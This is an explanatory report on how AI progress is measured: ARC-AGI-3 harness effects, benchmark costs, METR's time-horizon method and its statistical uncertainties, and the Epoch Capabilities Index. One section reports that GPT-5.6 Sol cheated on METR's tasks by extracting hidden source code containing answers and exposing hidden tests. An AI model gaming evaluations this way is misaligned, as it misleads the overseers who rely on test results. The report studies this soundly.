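The harness can affect a model's score more than the budget does. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave it two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores came from the same set of games.

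The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface used for every developer's models. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, but the harness does not preserve its hidden reasoning between requests. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work.

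| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

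The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this makes little difference here. With both harnesses at max, the gap is 36 points. Across settings, Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but barely change in the other. A higher setting does not always cost more, since the run at max was the cheapest of the six in both harnesses.

In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. Preserving the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI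 has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later confirmed that the harness has a large effect.

Many reports compared GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra had reached the top of the test with 99.9% and did not name the harness in that sentence.

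The popular comparison sets 7.8% against 99.9%, a gap of 92 points. The difference between the two models in the Standard harness accounts for 55 of those points, and the other 37 come from changing the harness for the same model. Astra was a large advance by either measure, but the popular comparison made it look about two thirds larger than the like-for-like one did.

The like-for-like figure still doesn't settle how capable Astra is in practice. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers, and someone choosing a product could reasonably agree. ARC Prize says the Standard harness allows a consistent comparison across developers, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Either harness can track progress if every model in the series uses it. The Standard harness has the advantage of leaving room to measure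 gains, since even GPT-6.2 Astra scores well below 100% with it.

ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

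### Whether developers are buying the progress

Even with the same harness and limits, a newer model may use more computation on each problem. Rising scores might therefore come mainly from developers and testers spending more. If that were the whole explanation, newer models would score no higher than older ones at the same cost.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models on tests, using token counts from Epoch AI's test runs and archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the models that set new records rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

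The price of a given score can fall while the price of the record score rises, because a new record can take far more computation than the old one. Suppose this year's record is 60% and costs $100 to reach, and the same score costs $10 next year. If next year's record is 75% and takes 30 times as much computation as 60%, it costs $300. That is three times the price of this year's record, even though the price of a 60% score fell by 90%.

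Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. They converted the scores to the logarithmic scale that straightens the S-curve, then fitted a trend over time with and without the cost of the run in the equation. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, the trend was 1.30 units a year before adjusting for cost and 0.68 after. A model family starting at 50% would reach 79% after a year on the first trend and 66% on the second, so about half the progress on this test was associated with higher spending. Adjusting for cost reduced the trend by only about 15% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

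This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show what any one model would have scored with a smaller budget. The estimates are also imprecise. For GPQA Diamond, the annual fall in the cost of a fixed score has a 90% interval from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, which had only 13 usable data points, the interval includes the possibility that the cost didn't fall. The data predate all the models that now lead the field.

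Other evidence also indicates that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

A later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware. Getting 81.25% of GPQA Diamond right cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66%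 a quarter, and the decline had slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for such tests, and that users don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that, across the market, the list price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models hardly changed. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that were more capable than existing ones at a similar price. The estimate depends heavily on how capability is measured. Leaving out six tests that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but made the estimated fall noticeably slower in two of Zhu's three calculations.

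Zhu's result doesn't show whether completing a task became cheaper, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. He tried to calculate a price per task but had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026. The results were compatible with either a rise or a fall, and he withdrew the per-task finding from an earlier version. His per-token index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, but this doesn't contradict the steep fall that Emberson and Roodman found in the cost per question. They followed only the cheapest model at each level, and Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for some score.

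Frontier runs may also cost more because models now attempt longer tasks, which would cost more for people to do as well. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, measured how fast the time horizon grew when a model's spending on each task was capped at a fraction of the human cost. It grew just as fast with caps from a quarter of the human cost down to one thirty-second. Models complete few long tasks, and those are probably the ones that happen to be cheap. Redwood Research acknowledges this but argues that what matters for the trend is the cost of the long tasks that models do complete, which is not high.

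The objection is therefore partly right. Higher spending accounts for a good deal of the gain on some tests, but models have also improved at constant cost. The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. If the cost of a record run starts at $1,000 and triples every year, it will reach $27,000 in three years. If it grows 18-fold a year, it will reach nearly $6 million. But the cost of matching a particular record can fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% for about $4,100 in November.

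### Reading a developer's table of scores

- Check that the old and new models took the same version of the test, with the same problems.
- Find out who ran the older or rival models. A developer that copies a published score has probably compared two harnesses as well as two models.
- Look in the notes for the tools each model had and for what the harness preserved between steps.
- Compare the reasoning settings and the token or dollar limits. If the limit was low for every model, a small gain is weak evidence of a plateau.
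- See how many attempts each model had, whether it learned that an answer was wrong, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- Find out who or what marked the answers, and whether the older model's answers went through the same marking.
- Look for the cost of each run. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain would remain at the same price.

If the notes leave most of this out, look for an independent tester that has run both models in one harness.

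## Measuring progress by the length of tasks models complete

METR, a research non-profit, runs old and new models on the same tasks and reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so results can't level off by reaching one. It has other weaknesses, which matter most when judging progress over a few months.

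### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR begins with tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. For most of 2026 it used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR then estimates how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have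 no usable human times. For those, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Next, the model attempts every task about six times, within limits on tokens and time. Longer tasks fail more often, and METR describes the decline with the S-curve that section 2 used for test scores, taking the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 20 counts as about four and a half separate tasks.

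Turning the equation round gives the horizon for any other success rate, as METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

The last step turns the horizons into a trend. METR fits a straight line to the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale:

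log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

If dates are in days, *b* is the number of doublings per day and 1/*b* is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also covers tasks of the same length on which the model's chances of success differ. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

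### Why Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of five hours and 27 minutes

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The slope links the two. In minutes:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

*β* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386/2.371 = 0.585

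Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or about two thirds. The fitted curve gives this model a 96% chance of success on a one-minute task, 88% on a ten-minute task, 71% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 20-hour task. It implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimates greatly.

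The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as for older models and concluded that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks". That may be true, but the 80% horizon is weak evidence that reliability on short tasks had stalled. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limits that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model does better on long tasks and equally well on short ones, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall.

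Better results can also lower a model's 50% horizon. METR recalculated the horizon of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although no result had become worse. The original curve was shallow because the model sometimes failed very easy tasks. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

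Giving all models the same slope avoids much of this. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, this version predicted better than any alternative METR tried. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a model can't improve on one without improving on the other. The better predictions show that the suite has too few tasks to measure each model's slope well, but the true slopes may still differ.

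### A doubling time from two models, and from five

The January estimates for TH1.1, published by METR (2026), include five models released over nine months of 2025.

| Model | Release in 2025 | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 | 117–480 |
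| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 | 170–729 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 5.33, or log₂ 5.33 = 2.42 doublings. The releases were 273 days apart, so the doubling time was 273/2.42 = 113 days.

The intervals are so wide that this estimate seems almost useless. If Sonnet's true horizon was 32 minutes and Opus's was 729, the doubling time was about 60 days. If the horizons were 106 and 170 minutes, it was about 400 days.

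That range is too wide, partly because both estimates would have to be at the edges of their intervals at once. The two errors are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. If they were, the 95% range for the doubling time would be about 72 to 259 days.

METR calculates each interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. It does this separately for each model, so the interval shows how much that model's horizon might change with a different set of tasks. If TH1.1 happens to contain many tasks that are easier for models than other tasks that take humans as long, both horizons will be too long, perhaps by half, but the ratio between them will stay the same. A doubling time of 400 days would require a set of tasks that made Sonnet's horizon too long and Opus's too short. If the two errors had a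 correlation of 0.7, a figure made up for illustration, the range would narrow to about 86 to 165 days.

A line through many models uses the same principle. Its slope is

*b* = Σ(*D* − mean *D*)(*y* − mean *y*) / Σ(*D* − mean *D*)²

where *D* is a model's release date and *y* is log₂ of its horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to every *y* and to their mean, so it drops out of the formula. Errors that affect only one model remain, but they partly cancel when there are many models.

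The line fitted to the five models in the table gives a doubling time of 118 days. The model furthest from the line, o3, is only 28% above it, even though the models' individual intervals allow most of these horizons to be wrong by a factor of about two. A fit this close would be expected if the models share much of their error, but five points are too few to establish that. The slope is also uncertain, since the scatter is consistent with doubling times from about 77 to 257 days.

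Using a longer period narrows the estimate more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9. Pairing it with Opus 4.5 and again taking opposite ends of the intervals gives a doubling time of 112 to 213 days, compared with 60 to 400 before, though the method is equally crude. METR's own fit to all its TH1.1 models since 2023 gives 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.

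METR later found that a mistake in its fitting program had affected all these horizons. The program included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time calculated from these two models would rise from 113 days to 130.

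### From seven months to less than four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimates of the doubling time have since fallen, partly because recent models improved faster and partly because METR changed the tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, TH1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
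|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 estimate for TH1.1 uses the original suite's results for models older than GPT-4. The estimates depend on both the start date, which changes down each column, and the task suite, which changes across each row. For the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. These changes lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line became steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

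Individual models' horizons changed much more than the trend did. GPT-5's rose by more than half, while the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth and stayed within its earlier interval. Comparing doubling times on one suite is therefore a safer way to judge whether progress is slowing than comparing this year's horizon with a figure published last year.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which raises the same problem as the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, though on a smaller scale. It ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse in the new one, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, but the difference in its scores was not significant. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both.

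### When the hard tasks run out

When a model solves most of the longest tasks in a time-horizon suite, its estimated horizon becomes erratic instead of levelling off as a percentage score does. The model fails too few tasks to establish the limit of its ability, so almost any large value of *h* fits the results. A run of surprisingly high horizons can therefore be a sign that the suite is saturated.

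This began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that its 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

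A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them in every run, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

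METR knows least about the longest tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people completed only five of them under timed conditions. None is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Short-term trends are also hard to measure because some models are missing from the data. METR tests only the models it has time for, and as late as August its chart had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Such gaps hardly affect a trend line that covers seven years, but they can remove half the points from one that covers six months.

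### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete and obtained estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. If that length doubles every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also put code that revealed hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same simple harness, but it thinks the wording of its prompts also affects how often models cheat.

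Suppose a model attempts a task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 67% if it drops them, and 83% if it counts them as successes. When a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, this choice can greatly change its estimated time horizon.

Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures something other than the intended skill. Dropping the runs may make the model look too good, because models may cheat more on tasks they can't solve. The lowest estimate is most useful as a floor. Applying the same rule to every model can still distort the trend. If a new model cheats more than its predecessor, a strict rule can understate the improvement and a lenient one can overstate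 it.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. That makes the evaluation less independent than METR's tests of models already on sale, though the summary did report frequent cheating, which was unflattering to OpenAI.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new suite, TH2, has much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment.

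The most specific figures come from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the January table.

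A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. That doubling time is just inside METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. It is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, but the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the task suite and the models have changed, and the choice of starting year alone moved the January estimate by 42 days.

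As a rough check, if a working week is 40 hours, the estimated horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 for Astra in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The agreement is reassuring but not very informative, because the two figures come from different suites and Opus 4.6's interval extended to 66 hours. These two figures alone don't prove that the horizon grew. The evidence that it did has to come from the longer series and from other tests, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, where Astra was far ahead of earlier models.

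The longer tasks should help show where a model starts to fail, which TH1.1 could no longer do for the best models. But it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and an estimate for a week of work can be wrong by days.

### How far the statistics can move the numbers

METR's March note calculated how much various choices and errors affect its horizons. The table gives the results for recent models.

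| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves of success against task length | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Errors in the human times | down by perhaps 30% (0 to 60% possible) | up by perhaps 20% (0 to 50% possible) |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | down by 10–15% | smaller effect |

These figures don't account for error from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error. It often makes an interval extend by a factor of two in each direction.

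Correcting for errors in the human times lowers the estimated horizon, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates. The strongest models get credit for solving "20-hour" tasks, some of which really take ten. METR estimates that four out of five timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added further random errors to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no errors. The result is very uncertain because METR had no data with less error than the original times.

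Almost all these corrections make the best models look less capable than the chart suggests, but they affect the trend less. Cutting a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, or two months of progress at a doubling time of four months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times. Cutting only Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would reduce that to about six doublings and lengthen the doubling time by about 9%. Over a period with only two doublings, the same correction would lengthen it by about a third, so errors in human time matter much more for a trend measured over months.

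Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a given model by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible curve, called a spline, and refitted the results of 26 models on TH1.1. For most task lengths, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

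A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the flat stretch was not just an accident of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results in the fifth. On average, the new method predicted better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. For most individual models, though, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

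They also fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing. It uses all the passes and failures to estimate an ability for each AI and a separate difficulty for each task, then measures how well the time humans take predicts those difficulties. This gave a similar flat stretch. It also accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while METR's kind of curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Running an AI six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of six different tasks.

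The reanalysis leaves the overall trend mostly intact. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their ability estimates, after rescaling, almost exactly match METR's horizons. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. METR's chart may therefore represent the growth in ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

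The flat stretch is more worrying for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If one-week tasks are only slightly harder for models than one-day tasks, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from a day to a week. If difficulty rises unusually fast in that range, models could keep improving at the same rate while their horizons appeared to reach a ceiling. METR could check this on TH2 by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and plotting it against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did for TH1.1.

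Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend curves that matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. He also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, compared with the factor of two that METR found when it tried other curves. The 80% figures are weaker than the 50% figures, since METR says they began as something of an afterthought.

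### Whether the tasks are too unlike real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence on whether AI will replace skilled workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize a single mistake.

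METR accepts much of Witkin's criticism. It says a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Witkin is therefore right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of an experienced employee's work.

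The objection is weaker against the doubling time. Suppose the horizon on real work is always a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks. The doubling time would then be the same for both. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, models would reach any given horizon on real work about 13 months after reaching it on METR's tasks.

But the ratio may not stay constant. If the horizon on METR's tasks is five times the real one in January and ten times the real one a year later, the real horizon doubled only twice that year while METR's doubled three times, so the real doubling time is six months instead of four. This could happen if developers train mainly on tasks that a program can grade.

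METR answers that it has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons. Witkin replied in Transformer that the other tests share many of the same faults, since their human completion times are often guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and developers train for all of them. If so, the agreement across domains is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same cause could make every trend steeper.

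More tests of the same kind can't settle this question, because the answer depends on whether models' success on real work keeps pace with their test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that the gap between the two is growing. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

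## Combining many tests into one capability index

A capability index can cover more subjects than METR's tasks do, because it combines scores that testers and developers have already published. Very few tests can measure both GPT-4 and the best models of 2026, so an index links those models through the ones released in between.

### Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

An index applies the S-curve from section 2 to whole tests and adds a slope, which describes how sharply a test separates models:

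expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* is the slope. A model whose ability is one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1, as before, and 88% if it is 2. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so it distinguishes only between models near its own level, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains.

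The formula comes from item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's results. Ratings on the Arena leaderboard are calculated with a similar formula, with another model in place of the test.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

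A's 50% means that its ability equals the difficulty of the easy test, so both can be set to 0. B's 88% on that test puts it two units higher, at 2. B's 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's 73% on the hard test puts it one unit above 3, at 4. C is therefore four units better than A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores: about 5% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one.

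The whole comparison depends on B. If B had happened to score 92% on the easy test instead of 88%, C's lead over A would have been 4.4 units. The lead also depends on the slopes, and would be only three units if the hard test had a slope of 2. We can't tell which slope is right from these four scores, but we could if a fourth model took both tests. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, it should score about 50% on a hard test with a slope of 1, and about 73% on one with a slope of 2. A real index therefore needs many models that have each taken several tests.

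### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the main public index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the research. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test combinations, and left out any model with three or fewer results. They then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

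The fit did not use the models' release dates, yet the ability of the record-setting models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with random selections of the tests, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the pace does not depend on a few unusual tests.

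They also checked whether developers were training for the tests they report results on. Models did 0.12 units better on tests that a major developer had reported than on other tests of similar age. This gap is equivalent to less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

A single number can't describe a model well if the model is much better at some kinds of tasks than others. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The estimated difficulty of the newest tests is also probably too high, because few models have yet scored well enough on them to estimate it accurately.

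The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with an old language test, and GPT-5's ability came out at 2.65. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher, but this doesn't mean it is 15% better, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

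According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 tests in June 2026, and a model needs results on at least four of them to be included. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and uses the other two sources to limit the resulting bias. Its separate mathematics index may be more informative than the general one for research-style problems. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall.

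Index points are easier to understand when compared with scores on a familiar test. In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index score of 138.8 solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with a score of 142.0 solved 19%. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, which at that ratio would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimates.

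Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so the values of existing models change. o3-pro fell from 148.75 in the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 147.51 in the September 2026 edition. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from an initial 159 in April, as reported in Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart*, to 161.71 in September. That 2.7-point rise equals more than two months of progress, so the values used to measure a short-term trend should all come from the same edition.

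### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI used the September edition to fit two straight lines to record-setting models, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line is fitted to 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line is fitted to 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year.

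The two lines overlap in time for a few months, which shows that reasoning models also started from a higher level. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap that would have taken non-reasoning models about nine months to close. A single line fitted to both groups would mix this one-off jump with the faster growth that followed.

Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing the two slopes largely means comparing an earlier period with a later one. Developers' spending, their training data and the tests in the index all changed between those periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

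### How long a window has to be

The same edition shows how misleading a short window can be. The table lists every record from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, with paces in points per year.

| Model | Release | Index (90% interval) | Pace since the previous record | Pace since GPT-5 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 2 | 2 (−7 to 15) |
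| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 24 | 11 (5 to 18) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 32 | 15 (9 to 21) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 7 | 12 (7 to 19) |
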